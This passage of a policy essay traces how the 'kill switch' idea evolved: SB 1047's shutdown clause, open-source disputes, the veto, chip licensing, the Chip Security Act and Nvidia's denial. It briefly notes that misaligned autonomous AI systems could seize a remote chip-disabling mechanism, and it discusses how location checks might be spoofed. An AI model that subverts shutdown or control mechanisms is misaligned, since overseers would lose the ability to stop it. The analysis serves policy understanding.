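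The new text was shorter and clearer but had two flaws. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of" the three listed items, so, read literally, a developer could have carried out a full shutdown by halting a training run while the finished model kept serving customers. The limit "controlled by a developer" also applied only to derivatives, not to "a covered model". The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, reproduced both flaws in its summary of the bill. It also described a "kill switch" as the capability "for an AI model" to enact a shutdown, although the bill required the developer to have that capability.

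By 22 August the drafters had fixed both problems. They changed "any of" to "all of" and applied "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well as its derivatives.

The shutdown duty came to apply to more models, even as the definition of a full shutdown covered fewer copies of each. In versions of the bill up to 5 June, developers did not need a shutdown capability for covered models that were exempt because they lacked dangerous capabilities. To qualify for the exemption, a developer at first had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such capabilities, and later had to provide reasonable assurance that the model did not have them or come close. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, so the developer of every covered model then needed a shutdown capability, even if it expected the model to be harmless.

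### Four copies of one model

Suppose a developer has trained a covered model, and copies of it are running in four places. The first is on the developer's own servers. The second is on machines it rents from a cloud company. The third is in the server room of a bank, which negotiated a licence and received the weights. The fourth is on the computers of strangers, who downloaded the weights after the developer released them openly. (A developer would rarely do all of this with one model, but nothing in the bill ruled it out.)

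| Copy | 7 February | 5 June | 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rented cloud machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank, negotiated licence | Yes on the wide reading | Only if the machines form part of a computing cluster | Unclear | Unclear |
| Strangers, open release | Yes on the wide reading | No | Probably not | No |

The first two rows are straightforward. The early versions included devices "remotely provided by agreement", which describes rented machines. The final text lacks those words, but a developer that can start and stop a copy on a rented machine controls it in any ordinary sense. The cloud company would also have needed the ability to stop that copy if its machines were powerful enough to count as a computing cluster and the developer was using enough of them.

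The bank's copy is the hardest case. On 5 June, the exclusion for open licences did not apply to the bank, because it had negotiated its licence. But its server room belonged to neither the developer nor, presumably, a cluster operator, so the definition did not cover it. If the bank had moved the same copy to a large commercial data centre, the definition would have applied. The developer would then have needed a way to stop a copy on machines it had not rented or seen, perhaps through an arrangement with the data centre.

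From 20 June the answer depends on whether the developer "controlled" the bank's copy, a word the bill never defined. The developer would have had control if the software needed its authorization every day to keep working. If the developer had only a contractual right to end the licence and sue if the bank kept using the copy, a court might or might not have called that control. The earlier versions listed "custody, control, or possession" and the later ones kept only control, which suggests that the power to direct a copy mattered more than where it was. The developer could have removed much of the doubt by writing a remote shutdown into the licence and the software.

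The 20 June text was less certain about copies run by other people than the committee's assurance implied. An exact copy counted as a derivative, and the definition covered only derivatives that a developer controlled, which excluded downloaded copies. But a downloaded copy was also a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which made it "a covered model", and the definition included covered models whether or not the developer controlled them. A court would probably have followed the committee's stated purpose. The August wording settled the matter, and the summary of that text states that developers do not control copies other people run after the weights are released.

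The bill would still have covered some copies run by strangers. If someone ran a copy on a computing cluster and used as much computing power as it takes to train a covered model, the data centre would have had a separate duty to be able to stop it, even though the developer had no such duty. This would not have affected a person with a laptop or a few rented machines.

The final definition would also have excluded stolen copies, since a developer does not control a copy that a thief is running. The bill instead required developers to take security measures against theft and to report any theft to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

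The final text's definition of "full shutdown" is unclear because it refers to models controlled by "a developer", while other parts of the bill refer to "the developer". If a rival AI company that had trained its own covered model downloaded the open weights, its copy would be controlled by a developer, though not the one that made it. Read literally, the bill would have required the original developer to be able to shut down its rival's copy. A court would probably have rejected this reading because it would have made the duty impossible to perform.

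Fine-tuning complicates the answers further. If the bank spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on adapting its copy, the result would be a new covered model, and the bank would become its developer, with its own shutdown duty. If it spent $1 million, the bill's wording would not quite make the result a derivative of the original, though the summary's description of a derivative as a copy or modified version suggests that it would be one. Under the June version, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text added that the cost had to exceed $10 million, so cheap fine-tuning, the most common kind, no longer met the description. This was almost certainly a mistake by drafters who wanted the dollar figure to be an upper limit. It might not have mattered much, since a copy combined with other software also counted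 as a derivative, and most models that people use are part of a larger program.

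## Did the clause threaten open-source AI, as opponents said?

The full-shutdown clause in its final form did not threaten open-source AI, because a company that released a model's weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies. But the best-known attacks came before the final text, and some were fair readings of earlier drafts. Opponents also objected to holding developers responsible for what others do with their models, and the amendments weakened that objection without removing it.

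### The case against the clause

Opponents argued that if the law requires a company to be able to shut down copies of its model that other people have downloaded, the company can comply only by not publishing the weights. The clause would then amount to a ban on releasing large models openly, even though it never mentions open source.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes IBM and Meta, complained that the clause threatened open-source AI in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The statement is undated but describes a version of the bill from before 5 June 2024. The Alliance pointed out that developers of open models give up control "by design", and it wanted lawmakers to work out how a shutdown could be done in open source before requiring one. It acknowledged that no openly available model was yet large enough for the bill to cover, but it expected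 open models to grow and thought the bill would freeze them at their 2024 level.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, made the argument in more legal terms in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm pointed out that the words "controlled by a developer" in the definition at the time applied only to derivatives (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It concluded that a developer had to be able to stop a covered model whether or not the developer controlled that model.

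Other opponents worried about people who build on open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in *Fortune* on 6 August that the bill required every model over a certain size to include a "kill switch" (Li, 2024, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*). She argued that programmers who feared that software they had downloaded might be deleted would be more reluctant to write code and collaborate, and that this would "devastate the open-source community". She expected students and academic researchers to suffer too, because they rely on open models and have little computing power of their own.

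Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener the next day that kill switches "sound good in theory" but would destroy the businesses that grow up around AI models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer "could pull the plug at any time".

This argument is strongest for people who choose an open model because nobody can withdraw it. The provider of a hosted model can raise its price, retire it or go out of business. A startup or a hospital that runs its own copy of an open model avoids these risks. If every downloaded copy came with a remote off switch, open models would lose one of their main advantages.

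An off switch of that kind would also be a security risk. Andreessen Horowitz compared it to a backdoor in encryption, which hackers can use as easily as regulators. The objection is reasonable for a switch built into the model, because an attacker who learned to trigger it could disable every product that depended on the model. The objection is much weaker for a company's ability to stop its own servers, which the company needs anyway.

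The firm also argued that developers would have to put a switch in every model, since the duty began before training and nobody could know in advance whether a model would be covered. This is unconvincing, because a company about to spend more than $100 million on computing power has a budget and can estimate how many operations the training will take.

### What the bill's supporters replied

Wiener had answered the first argument before Andreessen Horowitz wrote. Y Combinator, which funds startups, had warned that the shutdown and safety-testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". In a letter to both firms on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener called the phrase "kill switch" "evocative but misleading". He wrote that the provision applied only to models within the developer's control, and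 that he had always intended this. He believed that no version had required developers to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled, but said a recent amendment had made the point "crystal clear".

The amendment was the 20 June rewrite by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee acknowledged that the clause had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers and told them they could "rest easy" about an "immutable kill switch".

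Wiener gave Lofgren the same answer on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He said her letter described the provision inaccurately, and that the bill was "clear" that a developer was no longer responsible for shutting down a model once it left the developer's possession, for example through open release.

Two AI researchers replied to Li. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told her in an open letter that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement didn't apply to open-source models once they left the original developer's control. Bengio wrote in *Fortune* on 15 August that the exception for models outside a developer's control was there so that open-source developers could comply (*California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, 2024). *Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange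 the article.

### Who was right about the text?

The answer depends on the date, because the definition of a full shutdown changed on 5 June, on 20 June and again in August.

| Claim | Date | Wording in force | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance: developers must be able to stop copies they don't control | Before 5 June | February text, covering devices held by "a person" | A fair reading of loose drafting |
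| Wiener: it is "crystal clear" that released models are exempt | 1 July | 20 June text | Right about the intention, wrong about the clarity |
| Andreessen Horowitz: covered models count whether controlled or not | 2 August | 20 June text | A fair literal reading, though a court would probably have rejected it |
| Li: people may fear that programs they download will be deleted | 6 August | 20 June text | Wrong about deletion; the rest was closer to the February text |
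| Lofgren: a developer could turn off its AI system at any time | 7 August | 20 June text | True of hosted models even without the bill; doubtful for downloaded ones |
| Wiener: the bill is "clear" | 11 August | 20 June text | The same as on 1 July |
| Bengio: the duty applies only to models under the developer's control | 15 August | 20 June text, with amendments under way | Right about the purpose, and soon about the text |

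The AI Alliance had good grounds for its complaint. In the spring, even the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had described the requirement in equally broad terms. The newsletter Accountable AI, in *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real*, also concluded that the original wording was incompatible with open models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy and supported the bill, disagreed. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he said he had always understood the bill to exclude copies in other people's hands. He was probably right about Wiener's intent, but the February wording didn't include that exception.

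Andreessen Horowitz's reading is harder to dismiss than Wiener's letters suggest. Wiener wrote in July that the bill was clear, and he repeated this in August, after the firm had shown him exactly which part was unclear. The drafters then added the missing words. A court might still have declined to apply the clause to released models, since the committee had stated the opposite purpose and the bill treated exact copies as derivatives. But a company deciding whether to release a $100 million model might not want to rely on a judge consulting a committee report.

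Li's version had more problems. She wrote that models had to "include" a switch, but the duty fell on the developer, and the committee had rewritten the clause so that developers could meet it through the hardware that trains or runs a model. The bill did not provide for deleting copies on other people's computers. The early August version still allowed a court to order a developer that broke the rules to shut down or delete a model, and Andreessen Horowitz reasonably warned that startups relying on such a model might "suddenly lose access". But the order would have been directed at the developer and would not have affected copies that other people had already downloaded.

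Brookings, a Washington think tank, was more lenient with Li. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, which Brookings published on 27 September 2024, identified four areas in which opponents had misdescribed the bill, but called Li's claim about the shutdown clause "more ambiguous" than the others. The June amendment counted against her because, well before her essay, it had limited the duty to derivatives, including exact copies, that a developer controlled. In her favour, Brookings thought the gap that Andreessen Horowitz had found could have caused confusion until the final amendments closed it.

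Brookings, however, summarised Li as saying that the provision would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control released models, which is not quite what she wrote. The AI Alliance and Andreessen Horowitz made that argument. Li's essay is about users who fear losing the programs they build on, and it never mentions the developer's lack of control. The gap in the June text supports her argument only indirectly. If the duty did cover released models, a developer might have tried to comply by putting a remote switch in every copy, and her fear would then have made sense.

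Brookings also read the bill too generously. It said that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control. That is not true of the February text, which referred to devices held by "a person".

Lofgren's "no entrepreneur" claim was an exaggeration, because many companies already build products on hosted models that the developer can turn off. Her argument works only if the bill would have given developers the same power over models that people run themselves. The committee had tried to rule that out seven weeks earlier.

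Three organisations with a large stake in open models objected to the bill without mentioning the shutdown clause. Mozilla makes the open-source Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that releases its own models, and Hugging Face runs a website where people share theirs. They wrote to Wiener on 8 August, two days after Li's essay appeared, to warn that the bill would harm open-source developers (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, 2024). They objected to its vague definitions, the state's power to change which models it covered, and the promises developers would have to make about their models' safety. They may have left other worries out of a short letter, but if they had expected the shutdown clause to devastate open source, they would surely have mentioned it.

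### The stronger argument was about liability

Separately from her argument about kill switches, Lofgren said that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it, and that developers would stop releasing open models in response. Li also objected to liability for misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce had combined the two complaints in a sentence that the Assembly committee quoted, saying that developers had to build in shutdown capabilities and might be liable for uses "over which they have no control".

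Exempting copies outside the developer's control fully answers the objection to the shutdown clause, which is about whether a developer can stop a particular copy of its model. It doesn't answer the objection about liability, because liability depends on whether the developer should have released the model in the first place. A developer can still be at fault for releasing a dangerous model that it can no longer control.

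The committee's own analysis shows why developers were worried. Under the June text, a developer remained responsible for its model even after someone else had fine-tuned it with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model count as covered. Much less fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI said its models started to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at around 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. That is about one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion tokens GPT-4 learned from, according to leaked figures that the committee thought were roughly right. The committee doubted whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it up to the 3 × 10^25 limit.

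Brookings reported that a determined person could remove the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that releases weights therefore has to assume that someone will do this, and to ask whether the model would still be acceptable without its safeguards.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face thought this was too much to ask. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair for most uses of AI, but the bill covered only mass casualties and other extreme harms. A word processor contributes almost nothing to a ransom note beyond the typing, whereas a future model might supply knowledge that its user could not have found elsewhere. The bill exempted harms caused by information that was already public.

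Wiener did respond to the liability objection, with amendments that Calvin set out in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The bill had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a phrase to which Mozilla and its co-signatories had specifically objected. The amendments replaced it with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would take. A developer would be responsible only for harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled", and would not be liable if the malicious user could have done just as well without the model. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no obligations under the bill.

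These changes reduced the risk of liability, but releasing a sufficiently dangerous model would still have been unlawful. Brookings accepted that a jury might find it unreasonable to release such a model without restrictions, and that the bill would make open-source AI more difficult to that extent. It added that only the difference between the bill and existing law mattered, because developers already owed a duty of reasonable care. Wiener had made a similar point in July, when he told Y Combinator that people harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer.

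The opponents were right that the bill could discourage some open releases. Bengio more or less agreed, and saw this as a reason to support the bill. For open models much more advanced than those of 2024, he wrote, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". His example was an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could recall the model after its release.

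The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the law should discourage releases of that kind. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open models for new risks but not to restrict them yet. The AI Alliance wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use models instead of how companies develop them. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a June essay published by the research lab Answer.AI, mainly criticized the bill for using "release" and "deploy" without defining either, though publishing a file of weights is different from putting a model into use.

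Once a model's weights are public, anyone can use it, including people who don't intend to follow rules about its use. If the model could help them kill a large number of people, the decision to release it may be the last point at which the law can do much good. For other models, a rule aimed at release would burden developers for little benefit. Nobody in 2024 could say with confidence when open models would become that dangerous.

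No open model had reached the bill's threshold for new models, as the AI Alliance had acknowledged, so any effect on open releases would have come later, with more capable models. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that at least three existing models, including Meta's open Llama 3.1, were already over one of the bill's thresholds, but the firm had misread the bill. The threshold it cited, 3 × 10^25 operations, applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, not to training a new one.

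### What the exemption left out

Supporters of the bill had their own reason to dislike the limit on the shutdown clause. Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that people who said open models could not comply "have that backwards", since copies outside the developer's control did not have to be shut down. "Under the law, that is," he added. He meant that in a real emergency, the copies that nobody controls may be the ones that need to stop, but the clause required a shutdown capability only for models that a developer could probably turn off already.

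A stricter clause would not have solved this problem. Developers still couldn't have stopped copies outside their reach, so requiring them to do so would only have prevented law-abiding companies from releasing models. The bill's restriction on releasing dangerous models would also have prevented releases, but only where the risk was unreasonable. For open models, then, the liability provisions that opponents disliked addressed risks that the shutdown clause could not.

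### Did the opposition change anything?

Opponents of the shutdown clause got most of what they asked for. The AI Alliance had recommended limiting developers' duties to cases where they have control, and the June and August amendments did this for shutdowns. It is unclear who prompted the last correction, which put the words about control next to "a covered model". Calvin listed several changes made for open-source developers but did not mention this one. Andreessen Horowitz had identified the flaw most precisely, so its letter is a likely source.

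The August amendments also removed the explicit references to court-ordered shutdown and deletion, which were the best textual support for Li's and Lofgren's fear that a model might suddenly disappear.

On 15 August, the day of the amendments, Lofgren and seven other Democratic House members from California still urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The open-source passage in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) is about liability. The members called it "difficult if impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy. In a letter a week earlier, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had described outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify" and had also warned about users' privacy. The wording is so similar that the members or their staff had probably read that letter.

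Li's influence is harder to trace. Lofgren's letter to Wiener came a day after Li's essay and made the same two complaints, but it does not cite Li, and Lofgren's office may well have started writing it before the essay appeared. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, came out against the bill on 16 August in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to Pelosi and the eight members together in *Setting the Record Straight*. In it, Gandhi accused them of echoing industry talking points and repeated that the shutdown requirement applied only to models within the original developer's control.

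By then Lofgren had stopped using the kill-switch argument. The letter she and Eshoo sent to the speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August does not mention shutdowns or kill switches (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They praised the "great improvements" to the bill but still opposed it. They argued that it would push developers towards closed models, and that people in California could download open models released in other states. Wiener had told Lofgren that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

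A coalition of business groups also asked Newsom to veto the bill in late August. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) included complaints about the cost of compliance and uncertainty over which models the bill covered. Opponents had used the shutdown clause as a vivid argument against the bill, but Lofgren could drop that argument without changing her other views.

Li's warning still circulated after the bill's text had changed. Kohler (2024) explained in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a careful summary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 11 September, that the final bill covered only models "controlled by the developer". He also reported Li's concern that people would avoid building on models that a shutdown could disable, but did not say that she had been writing about an earlier version. He added that Li was reportedly developing an AI startup,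 which *Fortune* had not mentioned.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention the shutdown clause, kill switches or open source. He objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power rather than by their risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

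Newsom's phrase about a false sense of security referred to the models that the bill left out because they were too small, not to copies beyond a developer's control. The phrase would also fit the shutdown clause well, since people who had heard about a kill switch might expect it to stop more than it could.

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks before complaining that it covered too few models. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. He thought the real reasons were some mixture of lobbying, concern for the industry and Newsom's presidential ambitions. He found one person, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's message at face value.

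Mowshowitz argues persuasively that it was odd for Newsom to reject the bill as too narrow when he could have asked for a broader one. But he had no direct evidence of Newsom's motives, and nothing in the veto message suggests that the shutdown clause was among them. By then the clause was fairly uncontroversial. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) accurately described it as requiring companies to be able to turn off models they "directly control".

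Li had some influence on what came next. When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working with her and other experts on rules for AI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Her essay had also called the bill's size threshold arbitrary, which is much closer to his stated reasons than her comments on kill switches. Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that AI rules should be based on empirical data and made by the federal government.

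## Why were controls on AI chips called kill switches too?

SB 1047 put duties on developers and data centres. Other proposals concerned the chips themselves, which are much easier to control than models. A model's weights are easy to copy, whereas only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explored how governments could use control over chips to regulate AI.

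PC Gamer's headline about the paper said that academic institutions had proposed "AI kill switches". Sastry and colleagues had used the term themselves, but in their chapter on risks, where they warned that "remote enforcement mechanisms like kill switches" could make computers less secure.

### How a chip would switch itself off

The paper describes remote chip disabling only in outline. It would work roughly like this:

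1. The manufacturer adds a small secure processor to the chip to hold a digital licence. The licence carries a cryptographic signature, which the chip can check but which nobody can forge without the issuer's secret key.
2. The licence expires after a set period. A regulator decides whether to renew it, and the chip's producer handles the renewals. Remote updates can also change which uses the licence allows.
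3. Without a valid licence, the chip stops working or slows down.

A regulator would therefore stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence rather than by sending it a command. A smuggled chip would eventually stop even if it were disconnected from the internet, because its licence would still lapse. But this mechanism is slow, probably slower than someone who heard "kill switch" would expect. If licences lasted 30 days, a chip with a day-old licence could run for another 29, unless the regulator could also cancel licences early.

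The paper's main example was export controls rather than a rogue AI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but officials cannot see how buyers use the chips, so they have to decide who may buy them. A licence on the chip could instead restrict particular uses, and would still apply if the buyer resold it. According to the paper, software in a data centre could enforce similar rules without changing the chip. That approach is closer to what SB 1047 would have required of computing clusters.

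Sastry and colleagues warned that malicious people, "or even misaligned autonomous AI systems" (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), could take over the mechanism and use it to disable computing infrastructure. This could cause large financial losses and in some cases endanger lives. They also worried about privacy and abuse of power. They thought remote disabling might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high, and they weren't sure it was desirable even then.

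Remote disabling also takes up only three paragraphs of the paper's more than 70 pages. It is one of 12 "illustrative" mechanisms, which include an international chip registry and a requirement for cloud companies to report large training runs. The authors disagreed about which of the 12, if any, would be a good idea. They called this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" and presented it as something to investigate. PC Gamer was fair to call the mechanism "kill switches", but the word "proposed" was too strong.

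### What the Chip Security Act proposed

In May 2025 the idea of building controls into chips reached Congress as a way to stop smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced their version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*, citing an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

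The U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location checks on advanced AI chips, but not a way to disable them. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have had to make companies include a way of verifying a chip's location before exporting it. Licensed exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

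However, the bill as it stood in May 2025 could have led to a kill switch, though it did not require one. It told the Commerce and Defense departments to study further security measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Making such a chip slow down or stop would fit that description. If the Commerce Secretary found such a measure appropriate, the department would have had to require it within two years of finishing the study.

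Later drafts mostly ruled this out. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July, appears to delete the study of ways to modify chips. It also adds that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Bill Huizenga, the lead House sponsor, kept the exclusion in two proposed amendments to the annual defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

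| Version | Location | Disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, May 2025 | Chips must have location verification before export | Not required; officials must study ways to modify stolen chips and could then require them |
| Draft, 15 July 2025 | Location verification; audits, company certifications or signals from the chip would count | Study apparently struck out; "kill switch" exclusion added |
| Draft, 29 August 2025 | The same | No study; exclusion kept |
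| Amendment, 28 June 2026 | Exported chips must have a way to detect illegal diversion | No study; exclusion kept |

The 2026 amendment also exempts chips in the United States from its requirements. Even if it had required a disabling feature, regulators could not have used that feature to stop an American company from running a dangerous model in an American data centre.

### China's accusation and Nvidia's denial

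On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, by the security expert Schneier (2025), quotes a news report that the regulator cited "serious security issues". The regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and that the technology could be shut down remotely.

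American experts had publicly discussed adding both features to chips since at least February 2024, and the Chip Security Act proposed to require one and study the other. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* also mentions an American lawmaker's proposal from earlier in 2025 that combined location verification with "boot restrictions", which would keep some chips from starting up. None of this shows that the H20 already had such features. The regulator may have had other evidence, but the word "revealed" in its statement suggests that it read proposals for future chips as descriptions of existing ones.

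Nvidia replied on 5 August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies him as a former US government cybersecurity official, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the company published the post in English and Chinese. The post's central sentence says that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". This denied Beijing's allegation, and the words "should not" were aimed at Washington, though the post doesn't mention China or the Chip Security Act.

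Reber argued that a kill switch in hardware would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because breaking a single control could disable a whole system. He compared it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to decrypt messages, and researchers found serious flaws in the design. He also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

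The parking-brake comparison fits remote chip disabling well. Sastry and colleagues had made much the same objection, so Nvidia was closer to the researchers, at least on security, than its tone suggested. The main difference was that Nvidia called such controls "always a bad idea", while the researchers thought an extreme danger might justify them.

The post is much weaker as a reply to the Chip Security Act. It never discusses location verification, the bill's main requirement. It comes closest when it rejects "find my phone" as a model for a kill switch because phone owners control that feature and can choose whether to use it, but finding a phone doesn't disable it. The House draft had also excluded kill switches three weeks before the post, although Nvidia may not have seen that draft, and the bill as introduced still included the study.

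When Russell asked the Senate for a kill switch in 2023, and when *Fortune* reported one in Seoul, the phrase meant protection from a dangerous machine. By the time of the chip dispute, it had come to mean something objectionable. China's regulator accused Nvidia of having the equivalent of a kill switch, Nvidia denied it, and the bill's drafters used the phrase only to say that they weren't requiring one.

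The change probably happened because the owner would no longer hold the switch. A developer that can turn off its own model has power over its own product, but a chip licence would let an American regulator turn off a machine that a Chinese company or a German hospital had bought. That power would threaten the owner even if the regulator never used it.

### Is tracking a chip the same as disabling it?

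Supporters of the bill answered that locating a chip does not stop it from working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave the example of ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows.

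The group estimates that this could locate a chip to within about 50 miles and that Nvidia could add it through a software update. If someone moved the chip to China, it would keep running, whereas a kill switch would disable it. The exporter would learn that the chip was not where it should be and would have to tell the government, which could then investigate the smuggling.

But the reply only addresses the Chinese accusation about remote shutdown. The regulator had also complained about location tracking, and the American bill would have made location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. Knowing that the chip kept working would not reassure a Chinese official who saw tracking as a security threat.

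The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that adding location checks could make chips less secure. That is possible, since any new software can have flaws, and Sastry and colleagues had said the same of technical additions to chips in general. But the risk is smaller than with a disabling feature, which an attacker could use to shut down the chip. Breaking a well-isolated location check would only let the attacker fake the chip's location. Under the later drafts, customers could also avoid the signals altogether by using on-site audits or certifications from a trusted company.

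Supporters sometimes overstated what the bill prohibited. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. "Does not require" would have been more accurate, because the text says that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch. That doesn't ban Nvidia from building one or stop the Secretary from requiring one under another law. The text doesn't mention backdoors or spyware by name, though it also excludes mechanisms that undermine a chip's cybersecurity. (The 2026 amendment says "meaningfully undermine", which is weaker.) A court would probably still take the exclusion as a sign that Congress didn't want disabling features.

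Nvidia was less firm about tracking than its slogan suggested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a lead sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put it in writing. MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, asked Nvidia to confirm his account, but Nvidia did not respond.

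On 30 November 2026, Nvidia went further by announcing that it would require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The rule applies to "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In 2025 Nvidia had defended software features by saying that users controlled them. A feature that customers must accept is harder to defend that way, but it isn't a kill switch unless it can also stop the chip.

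### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Bill Huizenga's office reported in *UNANIMOUS* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026. By the end of the year, congressional leaders wanted to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December. Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that leaders might release the package within days. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act had not become law.

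Faisal describes the Chip Security Act's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring" and does not mention disabling chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged", which describes the requirement much better than "kill switch" does.

### An "off switch" for dangerous AI worldwide

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, used a similar phrase, "Off Switch", for a far larger proposal. Its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* called on governments to build the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" for shutting down sufficiently dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, so that they could use it if they judged it necessary.

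Governments could use MIRI's off switch to shut down AI systems in an emergency, or to stop frontier development everywhere for a long time, perhaps decades. The word "switch" suits the first use better, because a worldwide halt lasting decades would be more like an arms-control treaty. Governments would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, check that nobody was breaking the rules, and deal with those who did.

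A feature on a chip could be one tool for enforcing such a halt, but the two differ in several ways:

| | Remote chip disabling | MIRI's "off switch" |
|---|---|---|
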